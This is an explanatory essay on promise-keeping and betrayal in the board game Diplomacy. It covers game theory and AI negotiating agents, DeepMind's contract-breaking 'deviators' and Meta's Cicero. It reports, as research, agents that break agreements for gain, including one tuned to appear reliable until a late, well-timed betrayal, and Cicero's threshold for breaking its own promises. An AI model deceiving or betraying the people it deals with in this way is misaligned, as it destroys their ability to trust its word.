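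The best time to break a promise depends on the size of the opportunity as well as the date. Suppose there is no discounting and France loses 2 points on every remaining turn after a breach. At t = 4, France benefits from breaking the promise only on the last turn. An opening with t = 10 gains 7 points, so France should take it with three turns left. An English player who expects a breach only in the final year will be too late.

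These explanations all assume that somebody might be truly cooperative, or at least sincere. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, a patient player faces a series of short-sighted opponents. Everyone knows that the patient player would gain from betraying the opponents, but only that player knows how much. Whatever the true gain is, the player's best attainable payoff depends on the smallest gain that the opponents think possible. Reputation can therefore still matter when every player would like to stab, if some would like to more than others.

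### A third player with a better offer

So far, England's only worry has been that France will break the agreement on its own. With three or more players, France can also break it together with someone else. This is the normal case in Diplomacy, since the game seldom comes down to two players, as Anthony and colleagues note.

A small majority game shows how fragile agreements then become. England, France and Germany each secretly write down one partner and a way to divide 12 points with that partner. If two players name each other and the same division, they get those amounts and the third gets nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

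Suppose England and France agree to take 6 points each. Neither can gain by changing its own order, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium. But Germany, which is getting nothing, can privately offer France 7 points and keep 5. Both gain, and England finds out when the players reveal their orders. If England hears of the deal in time, it can offer Germany 6 points instead of 5. France would then get nothing, so it would have a reason to make the next offer.

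Changing the division wouldn't help, even if the rules allowed a three-way split. Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' totals would add up to 24. At least one pair must therefore get 8 points or less, and those two players could exclude the third and share all 12.

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) study games in which players, as in Diplomacy, can discuss their plans freely but can't make binding commitments. They argue that the Nash condition is too weak a test of whether an agreement will hold, because it considers only one player changing course at a time. Requiring that no group could gain by a joint change would be too strict, since some members might then break the group's own plan. They therefore count only joint deviations that would themselves hold.

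In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) define an agreement as coalition-proof if no group of any size has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all the smaller group's members.

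Germany's deal with France passes this test. If France alone went back to England, it would get 6 instead of 7, and if Germany alone left the deal, it would get nothing. The deal therefore breaks the agreement between England and France, and the same kind of offer breaks every other division, so the majority game has no coalition-proof division. The definition excludes England's counter-offer, because only members of the deviating group may reconsider. In a real negotiation England may get another chance to talk, so the outcome depends partly on who speaks to whom last.

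The same test separates the two kinds of Channel game. With t = 2, bouncing is a Nash equilibrium but not a coalition-proof one, because England and France can agree to stay out and neither would then want to break the agreement. With t = 4, both would prefer staying out to bouncing, but each would break an agreement to stay out by going in, so bouncing is coalition-proof. Bernheim and colleagues' concept rests on the assumption that talk can move players to a better agreement if they would want to keep it, and Aumann objected to exactly that assumption.

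Side deals in Diplomacy are harder to complete than in the majority game, where the two players get their points only if their orders match. Germany may promise France a centre next year and not deliver it. France has to compare England, which has kept its word so far, with Germany, which is offering more, and apply the same tests to both promises.

When two players' interests coincide, private talk is valuable in itself. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two each win a penny from the third. Otherwise, they each pay the third a penny. If all three choose independently at random, they match one time in four, and the first two lose half a penny each on average. If the first two secretly agree on a side and the third has to guess it, they break even on average. Two Diplomacy players attacking a third benefit in a similar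 way when they privately agree which of two regions to attack together.

An alliance can also fail from within. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random three-player games in which one player's gain was always the others' loss. In 54% of the games, there was a way to fix one player's behaviour that put the other two in a social dilemma, where both did better by cooperating but each had a reason not to.

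In one of their examples, three players each choose between two actions. A player who chooses differently from the other two wins the whole prize, and if all three choose the same action, they share it. Suppose two of the players are allies and the third always chooses the first action. If only one ally switches to the second action, that ally wins, but if both switch, the third player wins. Simple learning agents playing as the allies both learned to switch, and got nothing. Two Diplomacy allies who each try to get ahead at the other's expense can let a third player win in the same way.

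### Public moves and private promises

Third players can also help enforce a promise. If England stabs France and leaves it too weak to respond, Germany might punish England instead. Suppose England's peace with Germany is worth as much as its peace with France, and stabbing France would also end the peace with Germany with probability h. At t = 4, England's expected loss rises from 2 points a turn to 2(1 + h), and the threshold for keeping the promise falls to 1/(3 + 2h). The threshold is one third if Germany never reacts and one fifth if it always does.

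Germany can react to the breach only if it knows about it. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies reputations for doing what one said one would do, rather than for taking a particular action. The first kind suits Diplomacy, where the right order changes every turn and a record of leaving the Channel empty, for example, is little use once the fleets have moved elsewhere.

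In their example, high quality is worthwhile for a seller only when its costs are low. If costs are low 60% of the time, a seller known for always delivering high quality may average only 0.2 points a period, because it must also deliver when costs are high. A seller known for honesty can announce each period what it will deliver and average close to 0.6. This result requires buyers to be slightly unsure which actions are open to the seller. Otherwise there is an equilibrium in which buyers treat any attractive promise as a sign of dishonesty, and even an honest seller stops making them.

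Later buyers in this model learn whether the seller's past actions matched its announcements. In private-press Diplomacy, Germany sees every English order but not what England promised other players, so a reputation for honesty can spread only through what players tell each other.

France will probably complain to Germany if England takes Brest. But France would want Germany's help even if England had promised nothing, so its complaint is weak evidence of a broken promise. England can deny the promise or say that France broke one first. Even if Germany believes France, it may prefer to join the attack on a weakened neighbour.

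Victims of a breach sometimes have a reason not to report it. Ali and Miller analyse three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016). Each pair works together repeatedly, and the third person can't see what happens between them. More effort benefits both partners but makes it more tempting to let the other do the work. If everyone had to report every breach, the threat of losing both partners would support twice as much effort as the threat of losing one.

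If victims may keep quiet about being cheated, permanent shunning loses its advantage. Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and cheats are shunned forever. Bob has now lost Ann as a partner, so he has less to lose by cheating Carol. Carol doesn't know this and is still willing to put in the higher effort. Bob does better to hide what Ann did and exploit Carol than to tell her and settle for the lower effort that two people can sustain alone. Ali and Miller prove that permanent shunning can therefore do no better than leaving each victim to punish whoever cheated them. Temporary shunning can do better if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough, because Bob then looks forward to working with Ann again, and cheating Carol would delay that.

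In their model, people can hide a breach but not invent one. They note that allowing lies would only give players more ways to deviate, so shunning would work no better. Diplomacy allows lies, but it also makes every order public, so France can hardly hide the loss of Brest from Germany.

Other breaches are easier to hide. If France withholds the support it promised for an attack on the German unit in Belgium, England can't complain to Germany without admitting that the two had planned the attack together. In a public-press game, Germany could have read the promise, but England and France couldn't have planned the attack in secret.

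## Agents that break agreements and agents that punish them

A series of contests for negotiating Diplomacy programs, run on the BANDANA software platform, avoided these problems by making every deal binding. Entrants wrote only the agent's negotiating part, and a ready-made tactical module chose the orders. The platform's web page, *BANDANA*, hosted by the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, offers the programs that entered the 2017, 2018 and 2019 leagues.

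*Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes an entry for the 2017 league. A deal could contain two kinds of commitment: an order for a particular unit in a particular season, such as French support for an Austrian move in spring 1903, and a demilitarised zone, which was a list of regions that certain powers would stay out of for a season. The tactical module always followed the deals its agent had accepted, and an agent couldn't sign a second deal that contradicted the first. England and France could therefore demilitarise the Channel in spring 1901 and be certain it would stay empty.

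Agent Madoff played under rules that forced agents to keep their deals. It still had to judge the other players, because deals didn't cover everything they might do. It kept a score for each power, adding 5 points when the power supported it and subtracting 10 when the power took one of its provinces, and it was more willing to support powers with high scores. A contest under these rules can show how well agents find and agree on good deals, but not whether they would keep those deals if they had a choice.

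In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, mainly at the AI company DeepMind, first let agents sign binding contracts and then removed the enforcement.

### What a contract restricts

Kramár and colleagues added the ability to negotiate to the no-press agents of Anthony and colleagues, which had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Each agent has a policy network, which gives a probability for each set of orders a player might choose, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. The negotiating agents use both networks unchanged.

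A contract covers two players and the coming turn only. It consists of two sets, R_i and R_j, of the orders that players i and j may give. A player who chooses orders outside its own set breaks the contract. A set can be large, as when a player promises only to keep one army out of Burgundy, or it can contain a single choice that fixes every unit's order.

Under Mutual Proposal, the first of two negotiation procedures, each pair of players has only one contract available, and they have a deal only if both say they want it. In the experiments this was a Peace contract. A player breaks the peace if one of its units tries to enter a province the partner occupies, enters or holds a supply centre the partner owns, or helps another unit do either. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

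The Peace contract wouldn't settle the dispute over the Channel in spring 1901, because the Channel is empty and isn't a supply centre. England could sign the contract and send its fleet there without breaking its word. It would break its word only if it then attacked Brest on a later turn that was also covered by a Peace contract.

The second procedure, Propose-Choose, uses contracts that specify every order of both players for the turn. Each player may propose one contract to each of the other six. Each player then chooses one partner and accepts the contract that either of them proposed to the other, or both contracts. Two players have a deal only if they accept the same contract. If both players accept both contracts but prefer different ones, the program picks one at random. Since a player can sign only one contract a turn, England has to offer France better terms than Germany does to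 get a deal with France.

### How the agents pick a deal

To decide whether to offer peace to France, an agent playing England samples orders for all seven players from the policy network and averages the value network's estimates of England's chance of winning from the resulting positions. It then repeats the calculation with the peace in force, redrawing only the English and French orders that would break it. Keeping the other orders the same makes the comparison depend less on chance. If England's average is higher with the peace, the agent offers it. France makes the same calculation for itself.

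Propose-Choose requires a search, because there are far too many possible pairs of orders to check. The English agent samples many sets of orders for itself and for France, keeps the most promising few for each and considers every combination. It ranks the combinations by their Nash bargaining score, which multiplies the two players' gains over what each could expect without the deal:

score = (England's chance with the deal − its chance without it) × (France's chance with the deal − its chance without it).

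The score is zero if either player would be worse off with the deal. Suppose England has a 14% chance of winning without a deal, France has a 16% chance, and a German unit holds Belgium. The table gives made-up estimates for three contracts. In the last column, France could instead make a deal with Germany that raises France's chance of winning to 18%.

| Contract | England's chance | France's chance | Score | Score if France can get 18% from Germany |
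|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move their fleets away from the Channel | 18% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| France supports an English attack on Belgium | 22% | 17% | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 |
| England supports a French attack on Belgium | 16% | 23% | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Without the German offer, England proposes that both fleets move away. An English or French attack on Belgium would raise the two players' combined chances slightly more (39% against 38%), but most of the benefit would go to one player, leaving the other with less reason to accept. With the German offer, France no longer gains by agreeing to an English attack on Belgium, and the French attack has the highest score. France gets a better deal from England because it could accept Germany's offer instead.

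The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the bargaining among all seven players. They assume that each pair would settle on its highest-scoring contract. They then work out what each player could get from its best other partner, raise the no-deal figures accordingly, and repeat the process. They change the figures only part of the way at each step so that the simulated players don't keep switching partners.

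Measuring France's chances on a different scale would multiply every French gain by the same factor, so the score would still rank the contracts in the same order. Weak and strong players can therefore bargain without first agreeing on how to compare a percentage point for one with a percentage point for the other.

Kramár and colleagues call agents that used these methods and always kept their contracts Baseline Negotiators. They tested them in games with one to six negotiators, filling the other seats with silent agents, which were identical except that they couldn't communicate. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents when they used Peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often when their contracts specified every order. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

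### Two ways of breaking a contract

When contracts aren't binding, an agent can sign one and then give whatever orders it likes. The simplest agent that does this, the Simple Deviator, negotiates exactly like a Baseline Negotiator but chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing. It even ignores the orders its partner has promised. It may still keep a Peace contract by accident if the orders it prefers don't threaten its partner.

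A Conditional Deviator takes advantage of its partner's promise. Suppose England and France have signed the contract to move both fleets away from the Channel. A French Conditional Deviator assumes that England will comply and looks for the best orders it can find, ignoring the contract. If it estimates that these orders give it any better chance of winning than complying would, it breaks the contract. In the example, complying gives France an estimated 20% chance, so it would enter the Channel even if that raised its chance only to 21%.

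Both kinds of deviator beat the Baseline Negotiators in games with one to six deviators. Kramár and colleagues report that Simple Deviators had a significant advantage and that Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the negotiators. If a single deviator won three times as often as each of six honest opponents, it would win a third of all games and each opponent would win a ninth.

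The honest agents in this test were easy to exploit. A Baseline Negotiator assumes that its partner will keep every contract, even if that partner has broken all its earlier ones. It also plans its orders around those its partner has promised, so a breach can spoil its move as well as expose it to attack. The results therefore show how much a deviator can gain against players who never learn from broken promises.

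The Conditional Deviator is short-sighted too. It simulates one turn and then relies on a value network trained on games without negotiation. If France breaks its contract to gain a percentage point, the estimate doesn't account for England refusing to sign anything afterwards. This omission is harmless against Baseline Negotiators, because they never respond this way.

### Refusing to deal and fighting back

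Defensive agents negotiate and keep contracts like Baseline Negotiators, but after each turn they check whether their partners' orders were within the permitted sets. If a partner broke a contract with them, they treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

One type, the Binary Negotiator, stops offering contracts to the offender and declines any the offender proposes, but otherwise plays to maximise its own chance of winning. Binary Negotiators either won more often than Conditional Deviators or greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. Deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators in the game. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), DeepMind's summary of the study, describes shunning as a mild reaction. The offender loses future contracts with its victim, but the victim doesn't go out of its way to attack the offender.

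A Sanctioning Agent does. After a breach, it chooses the orders that maximise

its own chance of winning − α × the offender's chance of winning.

With α at zero, the agent ignores the breach. As α grows, it gives more weight to reducing the offender's chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, which weights this equally with increasing the agent's own chance. Suppose France has broken a contract and England can choose between two sets of orders. The first gives England a 15% chance of winning and France 24%. The second, which sends more units against France, gives England 13% and France 17%. A self-interested England would choose the first. The Sanctioning Agent subtracts France's chance from England's, which gives −9 for the first and −4 for the second. It therefore chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by 2 points and France's by 7.

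Sanctioning was a much stronger defence. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Defensive agents are at no disadvantage against honest players, because when no one breaks an agreement they behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators and keep the benefits of communication.

A defensive agent reacts only when a partner breaks a contract with that agent. If France betrays England, a German Sanctioning Agent keeps dealing with France as before. This response is narrower than the collective punishment in the theory of repeated games, but a Conditional Deviator benefits little from the difference. It breaks any contract that looks even slightly unprofitable, so over a long game it is likely to give several players a reason to retaliate.

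### A deviator that waits

An agent that breaks contracts less often might do better against these opponents, so Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator. It keeps every contract until conditions favour a breach, then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent never makes another contract with a player that has betrayed it, so a deviator can betray each partner only once, and its main difficulty is choosing the right turn.

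The Learned Deviator estimates the immediate gain from breaking its contracts, as a Conditional Deviator would, and roughly measures how much harm retaliation could do. To measure the harm, it finds the partner most likely to win after the breach, then takes the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all players other than itself and that partner.

Suppose a breach would leave France with a 30% chance of winning, its strongest partner England with 20%, and the other five powers with 50% between them. The measure is then England's chance, 20%. If the breach would instead leave France with 45%, England with 50% and the others with 5%, the measure is only 5%. England is powerful in the second case, but France is by far its main rival, so England already has a strong reason to oppose France and the breach adds little to it.

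The Learned Deviator breaks its contracts on the first turn in which the gain is above one threshold and the danger from retaliation is below another. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds and played more than 40,000 games with each pair. Every game had one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents.

| Best Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace contracts | Contracts specifying every order |
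|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Contracts kept, over all games | 99.8% | 99.7% |

An advantage of 1.7% means that the deviator won about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. The true advantage may be smaller, because the researchers reported the best of several pairs of thresholds and, if each game has a single winner, the standard error of the win-rate ratio over 40,000 games is about 1.4 percentage points. The deviator can avoid doing worse than its opponents by never breaking a contract, so the experiment mainly shows how little it could gain by breaking one.

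When the agent broke an agreement, it did so about four fifths of the way through the game. The researchers didn't tell it to wait, since the thresholds refer only to gain and danger. But late in a game, a strong player is more likely to find a capture valuable and its partners too weak to do much about it. Kramár and colleagues point out that people who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive late betrayal, and suggest that the game's design rewards this for both people and agents.

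The agent breaks a contract only when it has found a good opportunity and its partners can do little to stop it. It would probably have won many of those games without breaking the contract, so its 53% win rate after a breach, though high for a seven-player game, probably overstates how much the breaches helped.

The share of contracts kept can also mislead, because the Learned Deviator looks almost perfectly reliable until it betrays a partner. A simple search over two numbers set the timing of its betrayals. The threat of sanctions removed almost all the false promises, but those that remained came when the deviator had most to gain.

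Punishment couldn't entirely remove the gain from breaking an agreement because it only starts on the next turn, when the victim may already be too weak to retaliate. A higher α wouldn't give the victim more units or time.

### Whether punishers would go on punishing

In the main experiments, the researchers programmed Sanctioning Agents to always retaliate and never break contracts themselves, so the agents could not learn whether this was worthwhile. In the earlier example, England lowered its own chance by 2 points to lower France's by 7. The other five players gained 9 points between them without doing anything, so each would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

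Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if agents could change their strategies. A Sanctioning Agent can gain slightly by occasionally breaking an agreement late in the game, as the Learned Deviator does. If many agents do this, each has more offenders to fight, so sanctioning hurts its own results more and it may do better by stopping. The researchers conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation could gradually erode, and suggest that agents may need to meet over several games or have a system for tracking reputations. In the experiments, agents' records did not carry over from one game to the next.

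The agents also didn't have to learn to make agreements. Hughes and colleagues let agents learn this from scratch in a game where players could give each other gifts. Contracts could last more than one turn, and an agent that broke one received a penalty. Early in training, agents acted at random and were penalized for breaking whatever they signed, so they learned not to sign. The researchers had to force them to sign occasionally until they were good enough at keeping contracts to benefit from them. After that, the contracts were effectively binding, because the agents had learned to avoid the penalty.

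### How far the results apply to ordinary Diplomacy

Every contract in the DeepMind study covered one turn, so England and France could not have signed a single contract for Norman's exchange of an empty Channel in spring for support into Belgium in the fall. They would have needed two, and France could have declined the second without breaking a contract. BANDANA's binding deals were more flexible because they could name a later season. One-turn contracts avoid the problem of a promise becoming less attractive before the player has to keep it.

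The agents also detected breaches with certainty, because they had an exact list of permitted orders and saw every order the other players gave. Two players could never disagree about what they had agreed. People have no such list, and they may forgive a breach that looks like a mistake. An agent that retaliates until the end of the game after one misunderstanding could turn a useful ally into a permanent enemy, a problem that never arose in these experiments. The defensive agents also ignored hostile moves that their contracts allowed, such as sending a fleet next to a partner's undefended port.

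Agreements in ordinary language would be harder to check. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) addresses this difficulty in a different game, where language models trade and help each other across a board of tiles. It adds binding contracts because the players' ordinary agreements leave room for defection. In one version, the players' whole conversation serves as the record of what they agreed, and the experiments use another language model as a judge. Like BANDANA, this setup relies on enforcement, so it doesn't test whether players would keep their promises without it.

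No people played in the DeepMind games. The agents first learned from human games, then improved through reinforcement learning that did not keep their play close to that of people. Negotiators and silent agents also used the same policy network, so an agent simulating its partner had an unusually accurate model of how that partner chose its orders. Its estimates of a contract's value, or of how much damage a victim could do in return, would presumably be less accurate against a person.

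The defensive agents also did not try to predict betrayals. Each agent trusted a player completely until that player broke a contract with it, and never trusted that player again. If England had kept all its contracts with France, a French agent deciding whether to leave Brest empty would trust England's eightieth promise as much as its first, even if England could now take the port and win the game.

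## Predicting whether another player will keep its word

Before leaving Brest empty, France needs to predict what England will order this turn. The evidence includes England's record, its promise, and what it could gain by breaking that promise.

### Trust scores

Some early Diplomacy agents kept an explicit trust score for each opponent. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's Diplomat, described in 1988, was one of the first, and DipBlue (2015) is a later example. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the agents of this period as hand-crafted programs that typically negotiated through structured messages proposing alliances, peace treaties or particular orders, so the programs didn't have to interpret ordinary English.

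Agent Madoff kept a simple running score for each power, which rose with support and fell with attacks. Such a score is easy to compute, but an agent that relied on it alone would treat all of a player's promises as equally reliable, even if some were more tempting to break. The score also doesn't show what England would do if it broke a promise to France, which France needs to know to defend itself. A forecast that gives a probability to each set of orders England might write addresses both problems.

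### Cicero's parts and its results

Cicero, which researchers at Meta presented in 2022, forecasts whether other players will keep their word. Its planning module predicts their orders and chooses Cicero's own. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the messages, and filters reject those that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or look unwise.

The researchers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included messages, almost 13 million in total. They used these to train the language model and a second model that predicts players' orders from the board, the recent orders and the conversation. The planning module also needs a value function, which estimates each player's final score from the board and recent orders, without using the messages. Cicero learned this function by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human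 play, because agents that learn from self-play without such a penalty can develop habits that human allies don't share.

Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the latest version.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents didn't know that one of the players was an AI. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, while an average player would get 14.3%. Its opponents' mean was 12.4%, which largely follows from Cicero's score, since the six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. The player ranked first in that group averaged 35% over 11 games.

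The league tested the whole agent, so a good result doesn't show that Cicero is good at judging promises. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study which found that Cicero's moves are close to optimal but that people still communicate better. Cicero won eight of the 2024 paper's own twelve games, but each game had only two to five human players. If copies of Cicero filled the other seats, they held about half of all seats, and eight wins is not far above the six expected by chance.

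### Why copying people is not enough

The simplest way to forecast England's orders is to use the second model alone and predict whatever people usually did in similar positions after similar conversations. This is called imitation learning. Players who write agreeable messages usually make agreeable moves afterward, so the model learns that the two go together, but not which causes which.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how a liar can exploit a model that predicts moves from messages. In one position, their imitation model, playing England, gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer that the army go to Belgium. The researchers added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to the Belgian convoy, although England had agreed to nothing. The model then put the probability of a convoy to Belgium at 85%.

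Their explanation is that people seldom write such a message unless there is an agreement. In human games, an agreement leads to both the thanks and the convoy. The model predicts the convoy from the thanks, so Russia can change England's orders just by pretending the two countries had a deal.

Simulated games point to the same weakness. Against six agents that only imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%. When the researchers made it send about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. Their content hardly seemed to matter, because Cicero did at least as well when the researchers stopped matching its messages to its plans or turned off the filters against nonsense. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. Against six copies of Cicero, the version that sent more messages scored 15.7%, little more than the 14.3%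 expected if all seven players were equal.

### Adjusting the forecast for temptation

Cicero therefore uses the imitation model only as a starting point. It adjusts the model's predictions with an algorithm called piKL, from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The starting prediction is known as the anchor policy, written τ. It gives a probability for each set of orders a player might choose. piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to stay close to the anchor. Player i is taken to maximise

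U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ∥ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's own policy, π_−i stands for the other players' policies, and u_i is the score the player can expect. The last term is a penalty for departing from the anchor. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL(π ∥ τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over the sets of orders a. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as a player puts more weight on orders the anchor considers unlikely. Suppose the anchor gives a 90% chance that England keeps a promise. An England certain to keep it has a divergence of 0.11, and an England certain to break it has one of 2.30.

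The number λ sets the size of the penalty. piKL predicts that players will do roughly what people usually do when λ is large, and whatever benefits them most when it is small.

The calculation repeats the following steps many times:

1. For each set of orders a that a player might give, estimate Q(a), the score that player could expect given the current forecasts for everyone else.
2. Give each set of orders a new probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).
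3. Average the new probabilities with those from all earlier rounds, and use the result as the forecast in the next round.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge to an equilibrium in which each player does as well as it can after accounting for the penalty. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, an existing model of imperfect players who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The human anchor adds information about what people tend to do, including how often they keep promises.

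Suppose the anchor gives a 0.9 probability that England keeps its promise and 0.1 that it stabs France, so the anchor's odds that England keeps its promise are 9 to 1. If the stab would raise England's expected score by 0.1, Step 2 multiplies those odds by exp(−0.1/λ).

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Odds on keeping the promise | Forecast that England keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
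| 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.06 to 1 | 6% |

The promise still makes a difference when the temptation is strong. If the anchor would have been 0.5 without the promise, the promise multiplies the odds by nine. This raises the forecast from 12% to 55% at λ = 0.05, and from under 1% to 6% at λ = 0.02. At 6%, France would still have little reason to leave Brest empty.

The gain from the stab was fixed in this example, but in the Channel it depends on what the other player does, so piKL has to forecast both players together. If England and France have talked amicably, the anchor might give each a 90% chance of staying out. With the earlier payoffs and t = 2, England then expects 2.7 points from staying out and 1.9 from going in. If λ is 1 point, this difference raises the odds that England stays out from 9 to 1 to about 20 to 1, or 95%. That makes staying out more attractive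 to France as well, and the forecasts for both settle at about 96%.

If the talks went badly and the anchor puts each player's chance of staying out at only 30%, the forecasts settle at 19%. The conversation largely determines which of the game's two equilibria, staying out or bouncing, piKL predicts. With t = 4, where going in always scores a point more, the forecast is only 77% even after friendly talks, and it drops to 24% if λ is 0.3.

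### Allowing for different kinds of player

Using a single λ assumes that every player is equally tied to the anchor. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a range of values and draws one at random for each player in each round. The paper suggests thinking of each value as a type of player, and the agent doesn't know which type it is facing. A player with a high λ does roughly what people in that position usually do, while one with a low λ takes the best opportunity available.

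Cicero uses six values of λ, spaced by equal ratios from 0.001 to 0.3. The table compares this range with a single λ of 0.05. The anchor again gives a 90% chance of keeping the promise.

| Gain from breaking the promise | Forecast of keeping it, λ = 0.05 | Forecast of keeping it, Cicero's six values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point of the final score | 88% | 61% |
| 10 points | 55% | 31% |
| 30 points | 2% | 18% |

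Using a range of λ raises Cicero's estimate of the chance of betrayal when the gain from it is small, because the players with the lowest λ would break a promise for very little. It lowers the estimate when the gain is large, because a player with the highest λ would still keep its word about three times in four. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a wide range so that Cicero's plans would work against both kinds of player.

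Cicero also adjusts these values to the position. On the first turn it multiplies them all by ten to reproduce the variety of openings that people play, so a 10-point gain lowers the forecast only to 61%, as a 1-point gain would later on. It also raises λ when the outcome of the position is very uncertain, because the researchers had the impression that people pay less attention to small differences in value in such positions.

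Cicero uses the same range of six values for every player, so past betrayals affect a forecast only through the anchor. The imitation model takes the conversation and recent orders as input, and it may have learned that people who betrayed others in human games tended to do so again. But unlike Agent Madoff, which tallied support and attacks, Cicero keeps no separate record of broken promises.

### Three replies to an offer of peace

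Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, which has a fleet in the Channel. Both players would benefit from ending the fight, and Cicero proposes peace, which would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compare Cicero's plans after three possible replies.

In the first reply, England agrees to leave the Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

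In the second case, England refuses, saying that France has fought it all game and might stab it. Cicero now predicts an English attack with about 90% probability. It keeps its armies on the coast and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third, England again offers to leave the Channel, but only if France moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero rejects those moves because they would leave it too vulnerable. It still sends its fleet back to the North Atlantic but keeps its armies on the coast to defend.

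The third reply is as friendly in tone as the first, and an agent that only imitated people might have accepted it. Cicero turned down the dangerous part without deciding whether England was lying. It never labels a message as true or false during play. A message can change the anchor, but piKL then checks whether the sender would benefit from doing something else, and Cicero checks whether its own side of the deal is safe. (The researchers did use a lie detector when preparing training data for Cicero's messages.)

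For the current turn, France often doesn't need to know whether England lied or changed its mind, because an English fleet that stays in the Channel poses the same danger either way. Cicero's planning doesn't distinguish between a lie and a change of mind.

### Keeping private conversations separate

A forecast for one player shouldn't depend on messages that player hasn't seen. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France can't respond to a conversation it doesn't know about. If Cicero ran piKL for all seven players at once, France's predicted moves could depend on that conversation.

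Cicero makes a separate forecast for each of the other six players. To predict Austria's orders, for example, it runs 256 rounds of piKL for itself and Austria alone, using an anchor based on their conversation. A model given the board but none of the messages supplies orders for the other five players. Cicero considers only 35 likely sets of orders each for itself and Austria, because there are far too many possible sets to search them all.

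Predicting each player's orders separately ignores the coordination that other players arrange in private. Germany may have promised to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich. If Cicero predicted the two players independently, it would often pair German support for one move with a French order to make the other. Cicero instead samples 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those in which the players' orders usually go together, based on patterns learned from human games and self-play. It can then anticipate the kind of deal that France and Germany often make, but it can't identify the terms of the deal they made this turn.

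### How Cicero chooses its own orders

Once it has forecasts for the other six players, Cicero chooses the orders a that maximise

u(a, π_others) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

The first term is Cicero's expected score against the forecasts. The second favours orders that people would be likely to give after the same conversation, so it usually favours keeping a promise, but only slightly. If the anchor gives a 90% chance that a player in Cicero's position would keep its promise, the second term favours keeping it by 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066. Cicero will therefore break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than about two thirds of a percentage point.

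Four of the six values that Cicero uses to predict other players are more than three times the 0.003 it uses for itself, so it expects most other players to follow the conversation more closely than it does. If each side could gain one percentage point by breaking a promise, Cicero would predict a 61% chance that the other player kept its word, and would break its own.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue for this difference because the anchor includes people's mistakes as well as their customs. Even if people behave roughly as it predicts, the best reply isn't to behave the same way. With a high λ, Cicero would repeat moves it had calculated to be poor, whereas a low λ still lets it follow the conversation when two plans are about equally good. Cicero normally writes its messages to match its plan at the time, so if it broke its word, that would usually be because it changed the plan afterwards.

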